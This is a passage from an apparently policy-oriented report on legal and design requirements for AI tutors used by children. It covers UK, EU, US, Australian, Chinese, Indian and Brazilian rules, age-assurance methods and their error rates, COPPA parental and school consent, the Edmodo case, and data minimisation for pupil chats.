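Parliament has since put part of this approach into statute. LegalVision explains that since 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR has required providers of services that children are likely to use to take "children's higher protection matters" into account at the design stage. A&O Shearman, a law firm, lists three: how best to protect and support children using the service, that they may be less aware of risks and their rights, and that their needs differ with age. The ICO has not yet updated its code to reflect the new law, and Mondaq reports that the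 regulator is also working on a statutory code on AI. 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* says the government has also committed to a code on education technology. A provider entering the UK now will probably have to redo some of its assessments.

### How the Online Safety Act reaches chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written for social media and search engines, and it covers chatbots only where they resemble one or the other. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that a chatbot falls outside it if users can interact only with the chatbot and not each other, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Because of this gap, Ofcom declined in early 2026 to investigate the company behind the standalone Grok chatbot while it continued to investigate the social network X,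 according to CREATe, a research centre.

An AI maths tutor that works only from the school's own worksheets is outside the UK's Online Safety Act. If the company switches on web search, the tutor probably becomes a search service, with duties to assess risks and protect children from harmful content. A feature for sharing chats with classmates could make it a user-to-user service, which the Act also covers. The Act exempts some services that schools provide themselves, but it is unclear whether this exemption covers an outside vendor.

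Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes two UK Acts passed in April 2026. One lets ministers extend duties on illegal content to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. The other lets them restrict children's access to online services or to particular features.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), published in July, sets out how the government plans to use these powers. Chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on users under 18 and will be barred from offering them sexual role play. The planned exemption covers chatbots typically used in business or customer service. It does not mention schools, and the government has left the exact definitions to later regulations, so an AI tutor may have to enforce breaks.

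The UK's ban on social media for under-16s, which starts on 26 May 2027, is less of a concern for the provider. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) states that children will still be able to use educational platforms such as Duolingo.

### England's standards for AI in schools

The most detailed rules for a product like the tutor are not law at all. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated in January 2026, sets out product safety standards for companies that supply AI to schools and colleges in England. It has 13 sections:

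| Section | Main expectations for a pupil-facing tutor |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | State the age group and subject, and support claims about the product with evidence |
| Use cases | Choose from a list; the example tutor is a "digital assistant" and a "research and writing aid" |
| Filtering | Keep filters effective throughout a conversation, in several languages, for images and misspellings, and on pupils' own devices |
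| Monitoring and reporting | Log prompts and answers, alert staff to harmful content and possible abuse, and explain to the pupil why something was blocked |
| Security | Resist attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and test every new model version before release |
| Privacy | Repeat the privacy notice at intervals in language suited to the pupil's age, and keep the risk assessment up to date |
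| Intellectual property | Do not train models on pupils' work without the copyright owner's permission, or a parent's if the owner is under 18 |
| Design and testing | Test with a realistic range of users, including children |
| Governance | Assess risks, run a formal complaints process and make safety policies available |
| Cognitive development | Give hints first, show a full solution only after a genuine attempt, and report when pupils hand their thinking over to the system |
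| Emotional and social development | Avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", do not invite personal disclosures, and enforce time limits that pupils cannot bypass |
| Mental health | Detect signs of distress, direct the pupil to human help and publish a crisis protocol |
| Manipulation | Do not use flattery, guilt, peer pressure, false confidence or advertising mixed into lessons |

The last four sections were new in January 2026, and they would change the tutor most. If the tutor immediately answered 5/8 to the question about 3/8 + 1/4, it would fail the section on cognitive development. It should first ask the pupil what she has tried, or how many eighths make a quarter. A tutor with a friendly name that writes "I" would fail the next section, except in a short role play with a teaching purpose, such as language practice.

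The standards' section on intellectual property requires more than data protection law does. The GDPR does not always require consent, and the standards cite the ICO's position that "legitimate interests", a legal basis that needs no consent, is likely to be the relevant one for generative AI products used by children. But an essay is also the pupil's copyright work, so a company with a lawful basis for processing it would still need a parent's permission to train a model on it.

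Some of the expectations conflict. The tutor should not draw out personal disclosures, but it should notice them, look for patterns and alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. It should store as little data as possible, but also report on each pupil's time on the system, reliance on it and emotional engagement. The standards ease the second conflict by calling for reports that describe the kind of things pupils share but leave out the content. A provider still has to analyse all 200,000 messages a day to produce these reports.

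The signs of distress include "negative emotional cues in language or behaviour", which raises a problem for a company that sells the same product in the UK and the EU. Detecting such cues in typed words is lawful in both. A UK school might welcome a product that also detects them in a pupil's voice, but in the EU the company would have to show that this met the AI Act's narrow exception for safety.

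The standards carry no penalty, so they depend on schools refusing to buy products that fall short, and schools may not find many that comply. When the update appeared, Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools being used or trialled did not yet meet it. The document still gives districts in any country good questions to ask a vendor, because most of its expectations describe behaviour that a teacher can check in an hour with a test account.

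### Australia

Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes, which companies draft and the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers and enforces. The codes on age-restricted material, the last of which took effect in March 2026, cover AI chatbots directly. A service that could produce sexual content, or content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must keep children from seeing it, and the riskiest services must check users' ages. The duties grow with the risk, so an AI tutor that already filters strictly for every pupil should need fairly few changes to comply. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, exempts services whose main purpose is education.

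A 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act also requires the privacy regulator to register a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026. The code applies to online services that children are likely to use, the same test as in the UK's code, so a provider that already complies with the UK code will have a head start. Providers should check the registered text for the start date and for how the code treats products bought by schools.

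### China, India and Brazil

China differs most in restricting younger pupils' use of the technology itself. In 2025 the Ministry of Education issued guidelines that bar primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own, so the youngest pupils in the example could use the tutor only with an adult. Companies must also register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed further rules for human-like chatbots.

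India's data protection act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child and prohibits tracking and behavioural monitoring of children. These duties start in May 2027 under rules the government issued in November 2025, which exempt schools that monitor pupils for educational purposes or for their safety. An AI tutor run by a school could therefore record which fractions a pupil got wrong, but a version sold to families might break the law by doing so.

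Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents, in force since March 2026, does not allow providers of products unsuitable for minors to rely on users to state their own age. Using a school roster avoids this problem, but a consumer version of the tutor that could produce material unsuitable for minors would need more than a date-of-birth field.

### Design duties compared with bans

Some of these rules are design duties, such as the UK's requirement to consider "children's higher protection matters", which require a company to achieve a goal but let it choose how. Other rules are bans, such as the EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools. Bans are easier to understand and check. They also spare schools from arguing with vendors about whether a feature should be allowed. Schools would often lose that argument, because the vendor knows the product better and will usually have a reason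 why the feature helps learning.

Design duties depend on a regulator with the staff and the will to enforce them, and results in the UK have been disappointing so far. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026) cited to witnesses a recent Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Act's child-safety duties began. Nine months is a short time, and the finding concerns online services in general, so it does not prove that design duties fail. But supporters of the approach are also impatient. In *Five years of the Children's Code*, the 5Rights Foundation notes that the ICO has fined Reddit and Imgur, and asks it to do more to explain what companies must change and to check that they have.

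The evidence against bans is mostly about those that exclude children from a service. These bans rely on age checks, which children get around. The UK government's July response cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check, most often with a false date of birth or someone else's account. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) shows that chatbots are already common among children, so excluding them may also come too late. If a school removes its AI tutor, many pupils will presumably take their homework to a consumer product with weaker protections.

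A ban on a feature avoids this problem. If no version of the tutor analyses voices for emotion, the company does not need to know who is 12 and who is 17. But the legislature has to decide in advance what to ban, and it may decide badly. Software that detected fear in a child's voice could conceivably help a counsellor, and it is unclear whether the EU's safety exception is wide enough to allow it.

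Children's organisations generally want more than bans. The Children's Commissioner for England (2026) welcomes the restrictions on social media but asks for protection across everything children do online. Save the Children calls for high privacy defaults, safeguards for high-risk AI companions and stronger duties to build in safety. United Nations guidance supports this preference. In General Comment No. 25 (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explains how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. It asks states to make children's best interests a primary consideration, but also to respect their access to information, their views and their growing capacity to decide for themselves. A rule that treats a 9-year-old and a 16-year-old alike fits poorly with respect for that growing capacity. The committee does favour some bans, notably on profiling children for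 commercial purposes.

Bans suit features that an AI school tutor can teach without, such as targeted advertising, sexual role play and emotion recognition from faces, but they work badly for the central question of how much help to give. England's standards allow a full solution only after a "genuine" attempt, and no legislature could define that word for every pupil and every problem. The provider has to decide what counts as genuine when it designs the tutor, then test that decision with children.

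## Establishing a child's age and getting permission

A child's age determines which laws protect her and whether a parent must agree before the tutor collects anything about her. When a school uses the tutor, the district supplies each pupil's age and can usually give permission on the parents' behalf. If the platform provider also sells the tutor to families, it has to find out who is signing up and then reach a parent, and it can make mistakes at either step.

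### Six ways to establish age

| Source | What the provider learns | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School roster | Name, school, grade and often date of birth | Clerical errors, or a brother using the same login |
| Self-declaration | A claimed age or date of birth | The child lies |
| Operating-system signal | An age range | Someone entered a false age when setting up the device, or the child borrows a parent's phone |
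| Facial estimation | An image of the face, at least briefly | The child looks older or younger than she is |
| Identity document | Name, date of birth, photograph and document number | The child has no document, or uses someone else's |
| Prediction from behaviour | What the user writes about, how and when | A precocious 11-year-old writes like a 14-year-old |

A roster is the best source of age information for a school product. The district has normally seen proof of each child's age at enrolment, and the pupil logs in with a school account. The roster fully identifies each child, but the district already holds the data and can send the provider an age range instead of a birth date. No other check would be worth adding for the 10,000 pupils in the example.

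Self-declaration means asking users their age, and COPPA requires a service that does this to ask neutrally. According to FTC staff guidance, a menu that offers only birth years for ages 13 and over is not neutral, and neither is a box marked "I am over 12 years old". The staff also recommend using a cookie to stop a child from going back and entering a different age. These measures avoid encouraging children to lie, but they can't stop a child who wants to, as the Internet Matters survey of British children showed.

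With an operating-system signal, someone enters the user's age while setting up a phone or computer, when a parent is more likely to be present. The device later sends apps an age range without a name or birth date. California's law on these signals does not require anyone to check the age entered, so the signal's reliability depends on the person who set up the device.

In an identity document check, software verifies that a passport or driving licence is genuine and often compares its photograph with a live picture of the user. This works well for proving that someone is an adult, but many 14-year-olds have no photo ID and so can't prove their age this way.

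Software can estimate a user's age from behaviour, such as vocabulary, subjects and times of use. This is a bad first check because it needs data, and COPPA requires a parent's permission before a provider collects data from a child. It is more useful later, for finding children who got past the sign-up page. A provider that buys such a tool should ask for its error rates on 11-to-14-year-olds, because a tool that easily distinguishes 9-year-olds from 40-year-olds can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable near age 13.

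### How accurate is facial estimation?

Facial estimation software is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, and estimates the age of a new face without identifying the person. Its errors are the best publicly documented of the six methods because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software repeatedly. For the other methods, a provider mostly has to rely on vendors' figures or measure the errors itself.

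Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports NIST's October 2024 results for age estimation software from Yoti, a British company. Its average error for 13-to-16-year-olds was 1.88 years, the lowest of any entry. The software put 8.3% of 8-to-12-year-olds in the 13-to-16 group and correctly placed only 57% of 13-to-16-year-olds. That error was still lower than in NIST's first results, from May 2024, for which Biometric Update reported average errors between 2.5 and 5.2 years.

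The same kind of software does much better at keeping minors away from adult products. One NIST test, Challenge 25, works like the rule in shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. In May 2026 the best entry wrongly passed 1.7% of the underage faces, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Much of that accuracy comes from the seven-year gap between 18 and 25. A tutor cannot use the same gap for a cutoff of 13, because it would have to ask everyone who looks under 20 for more evidence, including nearly every teenager.

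NIST's pictures also differ from those a tutor would receive. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on one company's software, lists visa photographs, police mugshots, immigration application photographs and webcam images from border crossings. The age of a child holding a tablet in a dim bedroom is probably harder to estimate than that of someone posing for a visa. Accuracy also varies with sex and region of birth, so a provider should ask for results on children who resemble its own users.

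### What the errors mean for 100,000 sign-ups

Suppose 100,000 people sign up for the family version and 20,000 of them are under 13. If the age check passes 8% of the under-13s as 13 or older, close to Yoti's result, and flags 3% of the others as under 13, it misses 1,600 children and wrongly restricts 2,400 older users.

The check passes 79,200 people, 98% of whom are 13 or over. The provider could truthfully advertise the 98% figure even though the check missed 1,600 children. About one in nine of the 20,800 people it flags is 13 or over.

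The 3% figure is probably too optimistic for facial estimation if many of the older users are 13 or 14, because the estimates are off by nearly two years on average and will often put a 13-year-old under 13. The figure is more realistic if most of the older users are adults.

The provider can miss fewer children if it accepts wrongly restricting more older users. If it passes only people whose estimated age is at least 15, it might miss 2% of the under-13s and flag 15% of the others. These rates are also invented, but they would mean 400 missed children and 12,000 wrongly restricted users. This is probably the better setting for a tutor, because a wrongly restricted 14-year-old has the inconvenience of asking a parent or offering other evidence, while a missed 11-year-old's messages pass through the whole system without a parent's permission. However, the provider needs an appeal process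 that does not routinely require a passport, or it will collect far more sensitive data than the original check did.

A simpler solution is to have a parent open every family account and enter the child's age, so that the provider has to verify only the parent. The provider will lose some 16-year-olds who would have signed up on their own, but that seems acceptable for a product that parents usually pay for.

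### California's age signal and the choice in Adam's Law

California's Digital Age Assurance Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the 2025 text in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), the operating system must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device. For devices set up before 2027, it must offer a way to enter the age before 1 July 2027. The system sends apps one of four age brackets:

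- under 13
- 13 to 15
- 16 to 17
- 18 or over

The brackets match the ages at which a tutor's legal duties change. COPPA stops applying at 13, Adam's Law stops requiring a parental off switch at 16, and the other protections for children in Adam's Law end at 18. The brackets are less useful for teaching because a 9-year-old and a 12-year-old produce the same signal. The family version would still have to ask for the child's grade.

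An app developer must request the signal when a user downloads and launches the app. Once the developer receives the signal, the law treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. If the developer has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the signal is wrong, it must use that information. Suppose a technician sets up 500 school tablets with the same adult birth date. The signal then identifies a 10-year-old as over 18, but the roster shows otherwise, so the developer must follow the roster. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

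The legislature has since amended the act through AB 1856. *AB 1856*, the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, describes parallel duties for browsers and websites, so a provider should check the final text before building anything.

Adam's Law lets the operator of a companion chatbot choose between determining each user's age and applying the law's protections for children to everyone. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, says the law requires "mandatory age assurance", but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) includes the second option.

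An operator that chooses to determine age must start with the device signal. If the signal cannot establish the age, for example because the user opened the chatbot in a browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. According to Eichen and Leong, the state attorney general proposed rules for that standard in May 2026 and planned to finish them by the end of the year. The proposed rules would allow facial estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not self-declaration, so a date-of-birth field on a website would not be enough.

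Applying children's protections to every user is the obvious choice for the school version, because all 10,000 pupils are under 18. If the tutor is a downloadable app, the provider still has to request the age signal under the Digital Age Assurance Act, but it doesn't need a face scan or a passport from anyone.

The choice is harder for the family version. An operator that applies child protections to every user is not allowed to change certain default settings, including a two-hour daily limit, unless it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. Read literally, this rule stops even a parent from changing them. An operator that determines users' ages can let a linked parent adjust the same settings.

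New York's S9051B creates a similar incentive, since its bans cover minors and anyone whose age the operator has not checked. It also requires operators to delete the data they collect to establish age. A provider that sells in both states should keep the result of the check, such as "13 to 15", and delete the face image or document used for the check.

### The FTC's policy on age checks

Checking a child's age from a photograph can break COPPA. A photograph of a child is personal information, so an operator needs a parent's permission before collecting it, but the operator may not learn that the user is a child until it has analysed the photograph. An industry commenter asked for an exception for such photographs during the 2025 amendments. The FTC replied in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) that it had not proposed one and had not intended to.

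The FTC's *COPPA* policy statement of 25 February 2026 gets round the problem by promising not to enforce the rule in these cases. An operator may collect, use or disclose personal information to establish age without parental consent if it meets six conditions:

- It uses the information for nothing else.
- It shares the information only with companies that can protect it and that promise in writing to do so, to use it for nothing else and to delete it promptly.
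- It deletes the information promptly after the check.
- It explains in its privacy policy what it collects for this purpose.
- It keeps the information reasonably secure.
- It takes reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to be reasonably accurate.

The operator must also comply with the rest of COPPA. The FTC does not specify what error rate counts as "reasonably accurate", so a provider should keep the test results it based its choice on.

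The promise covers services for a general or mixed audience, but not those aimed primarily at children, which don't need to check users' ages. The family tutor, with a fifth of its users under 13, could probably rely on the promise.

The FTC's promise also does not bind state attorneys general, who can enforce COPPA too. The FTC can withdraw the promise, and it plans to review the COPPA rule itself. An age signal from the operating system is safer on this point, because the FTC does not count age information from a reliable third-party platform as personal information collected from a child.

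The FTC's policy statement may make general-audience companies more willing to check users' ages. These companies have had a legal reason not to look closely, since learning that a user is 11 triggers COPPA's duties. Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells age checks, predicted that this "actual knowledge" paradox might begin to resolve in 2026, according to IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*. The statement removes one risk of checking, but a company that finds an 11-year-old still has to get a parent's permission or stop collecting the child's data.

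### Getting a parent's permission

Suppose an 11-year-old tries to open a family account. The provider may ask her for a parent's email address or mobile number, but only to request permission. It then sends the parent a notice explaining what data it wants to collect, how it will use the data and who else will receive it. The child cannot start chatting while the provider waits for a reply. If the parent does not reply within a reasonable time, the provider must delete the contact details.

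The permission must come through a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person giving it is the parent. The rule, as set out in the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, lists methods that qualify:

- The parent signs a form and returns it by post, fax or scan.
- The parent pays with a card or online account that notifies the account holder of each transaction.
- The parent speaks to trained staff by telephone or video.
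- The provider checks the parent's government ID against a database, or trained staff confirm that a photo ID matches a picture of the parent's face.
- The parent answers multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not reasonably answer.
- The parent replies to an email or text message and the provider confirms the reply with a further step, such as a second message, a letter or a call.

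A platform provider may use the email and text methods only if it does not disclose the child's information to third parties. Sharing information with a model provider that only generates the tutor's answers probably counts as support for the service's internal operations, which the rule does not treat as disclosure. If the contract also lets the model provider use the chats for its own purposes, the platform provider needs one of the stricter methods and usually a separate permission for the disclosure, which makes it harder for parents to sign up.

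None of these methods reliably proves that the adult is the child's parent. Under FTC staff guidance, an operator that properly uses a card or government ID does not need to confirm the relationship, so an aunt with a credit card would pass. A group led by the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which rates video games, asked the FTC to accept facial age estimation as proof that the person consenting is an adult. The FTC rejected the proposal in 2024 but let the group apply again because it expected more evidence from NIST, National Law Review reported. Facial age estimation is better suited to confirming that a parent is an adult than to telling 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds, since most parents look well over 25.

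Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of Play* (2021) notes that the approved methods have practical problems. Some parents have no credit card and others won't send their ID to a stranger, so FTC staff suggest offering at least one alternative. For a paid family tutor, the subscription payment is the most convenient method, because the parent has to make it anyway. A free version could use text messages if it discloses none of the child's data.

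The provider must ask parents for permission again before it materially changes what it collects or how it uses the data, as it might by adding a voice mode to a text-only tutor. Parents may also review what the provider has collected from their child and have it deleted. A child who writes about trouble at home may not realise that the parent she is writing about can ask to read it.

### When a school can consent for parents

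Asking the parents of 4,000 pupils would be slow, and a teacher could not use the tutor with a whole class until every parent had replied. FTC guidance therefore lets a school consent on parents' behalf if the provider collects the data for the school's use and benefit and for no other commercial purpose. The provider must give the school the same notice it would give a parent, and let the school review the data, have it deleted and stop further collection.

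The provider must also make sure the permission comes from the school, "and not a child pretending to be a teacher". FTC staff recommend that the school or district, rather than individual teachers, make the decision, and that it consider telling parents which services it has approved. In the example, the district should sign once for all its schools and publish the provider's notice on its website. This takes little effort and gives parents a chance to object before their children start.

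These rules rest on guidance. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding school authorization to the COPPA rule, with definitions of "school" and of the educational purposes a school could approve. It left this out of the final amendments in 2025 because the Department of Education had announced plans to change its FERPA regulations and the FTC wanted to avoid a conflict. The FTC said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

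The privacy group PIPC called the decision unacceptable. It argued that there was no reason to wait, because the FTC regulates education technology companies and the Department of Education does not, and that schools lost a clear standard for vendors. The criticism is persuasive because, although schools can still consent, the rule does not define the line between the school's benefit and the company's. A provider that studies pupils' chats to improve the district's own tutor may be within the limit, while one that uses them to design a new product probably is not. A district can settle this for itself by listing the permitted uses in the contract.

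COPPA permission covers the data the provider collects from the child, while FERPA governs the records the district gives the provider, starting with the roster. To share those records under the "school official" exception, the district must also state in its annual FERPA notice to parents who counts as a school official and what counts as a legitimate educational interest. If the notice mentions only teachers and administrators, the district should amend it before sharing any records with the tutor's provider.

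### The Edmodo case

Edmodo, an online learning platform with 100 million users worldwide, relied on schools' permission but did not respect its limits. In May 2023 the US government accused it of collecting personal data from at least 36 million American children without their parents' consent, according to THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023).

The FTC says Edmodo failed in two main ways. It used pupils' data for advertising, which no school can authorise on a parent's behalf, and it left schools and teachers to obtain permission without giving them the information they needed. Teachers who signed up for the free service saw little more than a link to the terms, which they did not have to open. The terms falsely stated that schools were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice in itself, the first time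 it had made such a claim about a company's dealings with schools.

The government suspended the settlement's $6 million penalty, about 17 cents per child, because Edmodo could not pay. The company had already closed its American service, so the penalty was not much of a deterrent. The order also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it had built with children's data without permission from a parent or school. This requirement should worry an AI company more, because retraining a model can cost far more than a fine of this size.

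If a vendor's terms make the school responsible for the vendor's own COPPA compliance, as they did in this case, the district should ask for different terms or choose another vendor.

### Ages of digital consent in Europe

In Europe, a parent may need to give permission for an older child, depending on the age of consent their country has set under the GDPR. Ireland and Germany chose 16, France 15, Austria 14, and Sweden and the UK 13. Several governments have been debating higher ages, so a provider should check the current figure before it launches.

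If the family version relies on consent, a 14-year-old would need a parent's permission in Dublin but not in Manchester. The provider must make reasonable efforts to verify that the permission comes from a parent, but unlike COPPA, the GDPR does not list approved methods. The provider could reuse those of its American methods that collect little data, such as email confirmation. Requiring a passport scan for a fractions tutor would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement to collect no more data than necessary.

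Reaching that age does not end a child's other protections. The UK's Children's Code still covers a 14-year-old who can consent alone.

### The dispute over age checks

Critics object that age checks reduce everyone's privacy, because a service cannot find the children among its users without checking the adults too. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the technology think tank ITIF, opposes age checks for all users and calls it backwards to protect children by making chatbots collect more personal information. Anonymity is also valuable to people who ask a chatbot about an illness, a debt or an abusive partner, and they may stop asking if they first have to show a passport.

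Collecting identity documents to check age creates a security risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

Supporters answer that companies can check ages without keeping such a collection. The FTC's policy requires prompt deletion, and the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called age verification "the most child protective technology to emerge in decades", as the law firm Pillsbury reports. Deletion reduces the damage a later breach can do. However, users have to trust that the company has deleted the data, and deletion does not help people who are unwilling to upload a document at all.

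Device signals are better because an app receives only an age range. *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025), from the office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, calls California's system "privacy-first". Wicks would be expected to praise her own bill, but *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, also considers it an advance on earlier approaches, with room for improvement. Cryptographic proofs can offer similar privacy with stronger evidence of age. A trusted body checks a person's document once and issues a digital credential, which can later prove that the person is over 13 without revealing her name or birth date. The trusted body still has to see the document, and a child can still borrow a parent's phone.

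Ambrose would go further and replace universal checks with a "child flag" that parents can switch on in a device's settings. Adults would reveal nothing. This approach differs from California's mainly in how it treats a user whose age nobody has indicated. The flag system counts that user as an adult, which is better for adults' privacy but leaves out children whose parents never open the settings, including some who probably need protection most.

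A learning product can avoid most of this dispute by giving every user the protections meant for children. An adult who uses a maths tutor loses little if it shows no targeted advertising and never flirts, and will rarely reach the daily time limit. Many adults who use a general chatbot want long conversations and a memory, so they would lose much more if they were treated as children. The case for some form of age check is therefore stronger for general chatbots.

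## Deciding what data the agent may collect and share

Even with permission to collect a pupil's data, a provider still has to decide which data the tutor needs. COPPA prohibits requiring a child to give more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. To follow that rule, the provider has to know everything it collects. Providers usually keep track with a data map, which lists each kind of data, why they collect it and who receives it.

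### Building the data map

The easiest way to build a data map is to have someone at the platform provider log in with a test pupil account, ask about fractions, upload an essay and try the microphone, while an engineer records what each step sends and where it goes. In *Reminder*, a guide to the amended COPPA rule, Germano advises companies to follow data from collection through sharing to deletion and to compare the result with their published policies. The provider should then ask what would stop working without each item of data, and drop the item if nobody can name anything.

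For the example tutor, the result might look like this:

| Item | Purpose | Recipients | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Answer the question; notice signs of danger | Platform provider, filter company, model provider | Keep, but remove names before the model call |
| Essay | Give feedback; let the teacher review it | Platform provider, model provider, teacher | Keep the text; drop the name header and file metadata |
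| Voice | Let pupils speak instead of typing | None, if the device transcribes it | Reduce to a transcript; drop the recording |
| Device identifier | Keep the login secure; trace crashes | Platform provider, hosting company | Reduce to a random session number; drop advertising IDs |
| Inferred ability | Choose the next problem | Platform provider, teacher | Reduce to skills in the current course |
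| Usage log | Find faults; show the teacher what pupils practised | Platform provider, teacher | Reduce to counts and rounded times; drop keystrokes |

A pupil's inferred ability is easy to overlook as data because the tutor works it out from wrong answers and the child never types it in. A note that a pupil needs practice with unlike denominators helps the tutor choose her next problems, but a label such as "low ability" adds little and could stay on her record for years.

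COPPA lets a provider collect a device identifier without a parent's permission if the identifier is used only to support the service's internal operations. Under the FTC's 2025 amendments, the provider's online notice must describe those operations in general terms and explain how the provider prevents other uses of the identifier. The notice must also name the third parties that receive children's data, so a provider without a data map will struggle to write it.

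Usage logs can identify a pupil even though they contain no sentences. *Too Detailed to Share?* (2025) found that detailed learning records, including some from secondary schools, are highly susceptible to re-identification through timestamps. A classmate who knows when a pupil logged in on three evenings might be able to pick out her record without a name. Rounding the times helps, but how much it helps depends on the number of students and the variety of settings in the data.

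The district should check the provider's data map before any pupil uses the tutor. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a teachers' union, has negotiated contract terms that include this step, and Microsoft was the first company to sign them. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), or the AFT standard, allows a provider to collect only what is strictly necessary for the product. Its checklist calls for a privacy officer to review the data map before any pilot with real data. But where the form has a space for a list of approved operational data, Microsoft wrote that the data depends on which services a customer uses and how it configures them. That is true of a company with so many products, but a district that wants a list will have to press Microsoft for one.

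### What audits of learning apps have found

A provider's data map can be wrong even if the provider is honest, because many apps contain software kits from other companies that collect data themselves. The FTC alleged that Apitor Technology let such a kit collect children's personal information without notifying parents or getting their consent. Davis Polk reports that Apitor settled in September 2025.

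Researchers can find these flows by recording the traffic an app sends. In *Analysing Privacy Risks in Children's Educational Apps in Australia*, Jin, Masood and colleagues examined about 200 Android apps, some recommended by schools and others from Google's children's and education categories. Of these apps, 89.3% made outside connections before the user did anything, and 83.6% sent persistent identifiers. Only about one in four fully matched its privacy policy, and apps branded for children did worse on this measure than general ones. According to Education Matters' *Audit finds school approved apps harvesting student data within seconds*, 67.9% of the apps contained trackers such as analytics and advertising tools.

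These figures do not show that most learning apps sell children's data. The identifiers in the Australian audit included advertising IDs, but also Firebase IDs, which developers often use for routine jobs such as crash reports. In an earlier benchmark, Internet Safety Labs, which tests apps, saw traffic to data brokers from only six strictly educational apps, or 2.0%. There are also signs of improvement. Jin and colleagues cite two studies of children's apps in which the share sending Android's advertising ID fell from 59% to 8.8% after app stores tightened their rules.

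Keith, Giboney and colleagues (2025), in *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing*, compared apps' traffic with their contracts, which is more useful to a district. They identified more than 3,000 apps in use across Utah and tested 100. Some collected data that their agreements did not cover and shared it with third parties, including advertisers. Most vendors responded well when the investigators contacted them, but some ignored them.

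A district could apply Utah's method to an AI tutor, but it would see only the traffic that leaves the pupil's device. The platform provider calls the model from its own server, so nobody outside can see the full prompt or who else receives it. The district should ask for the complete prompts the provider sent for a test account and compare them with the map.

### Why free conversation defeats minimisation

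Data minimisation usually means removing unnecessary fields from a form, but this doesn't work for a tutor that accepts free text, because a child can type anything. The 10-year-old who asked about fractions mentioned her family and her health without being asked.

Personal details are common in tutoring transcripts. In *Redact or Keep?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the personal information in maths transcripts from two online tutoring companies. Excluding a set chosen for its difficult names, about 60% of the short question-and-answer dialogues and 96% of the longer one-to-one lessons contained personal information. Most of it was names, including those of tutors and relatives. Children may mention fewer names to software than to a human tutor, so the rate for an AI tutor could be lower.

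Details can also identify a child when her name is left out. For example, a school may have only one fifth-grader who moved to her grandmother's last weekend. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models use memories, notes that ordinary details can identify someone when combined, and that removing identifiers does not make a personal story anonymous.

The provider can avoid prompting pupils to disclose more by instructing the tutor not to ask about home or health unless there is a safety concern, and by reminding pupils not to type addresses or other people's names. It should not block every personal remark, because a counsellor may need to know about a pupil's stomach aches. Some personal messages will therefore still arrive, and the provider has to limit who gets a copy.

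### Keeping identities away from the model provider

One remedy is to replace names with tokens before calling the model. If a pupil types "im maria lopez and mr chen says my answer is wrong", the platform's software sends the model provider "im PUPIL_1 and TEACHER_1 says my answer is wrong". It keeps a table on its own server that links each token to a name. If the model's answer begins with "PUPIL_1", the software puts "Maria" back before the child sees it. The software can use the school roster to search for the names of classmates and teachers. But this search can miss people who aren't on the roster, such as a cousin or a friend at another school, and it can mistake ordinary words such as "grace", "mark" and "will" for names.

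When software that removes personal data wrongly replaces a name, it usually does little harm. A model can still solve a math problem that includes "Jordan has 15 apples" if a token replaces "Jordan". But if the software mistakes the fraction 3/8 for a date and hides it, the model loses a number it needs to solve the problem.

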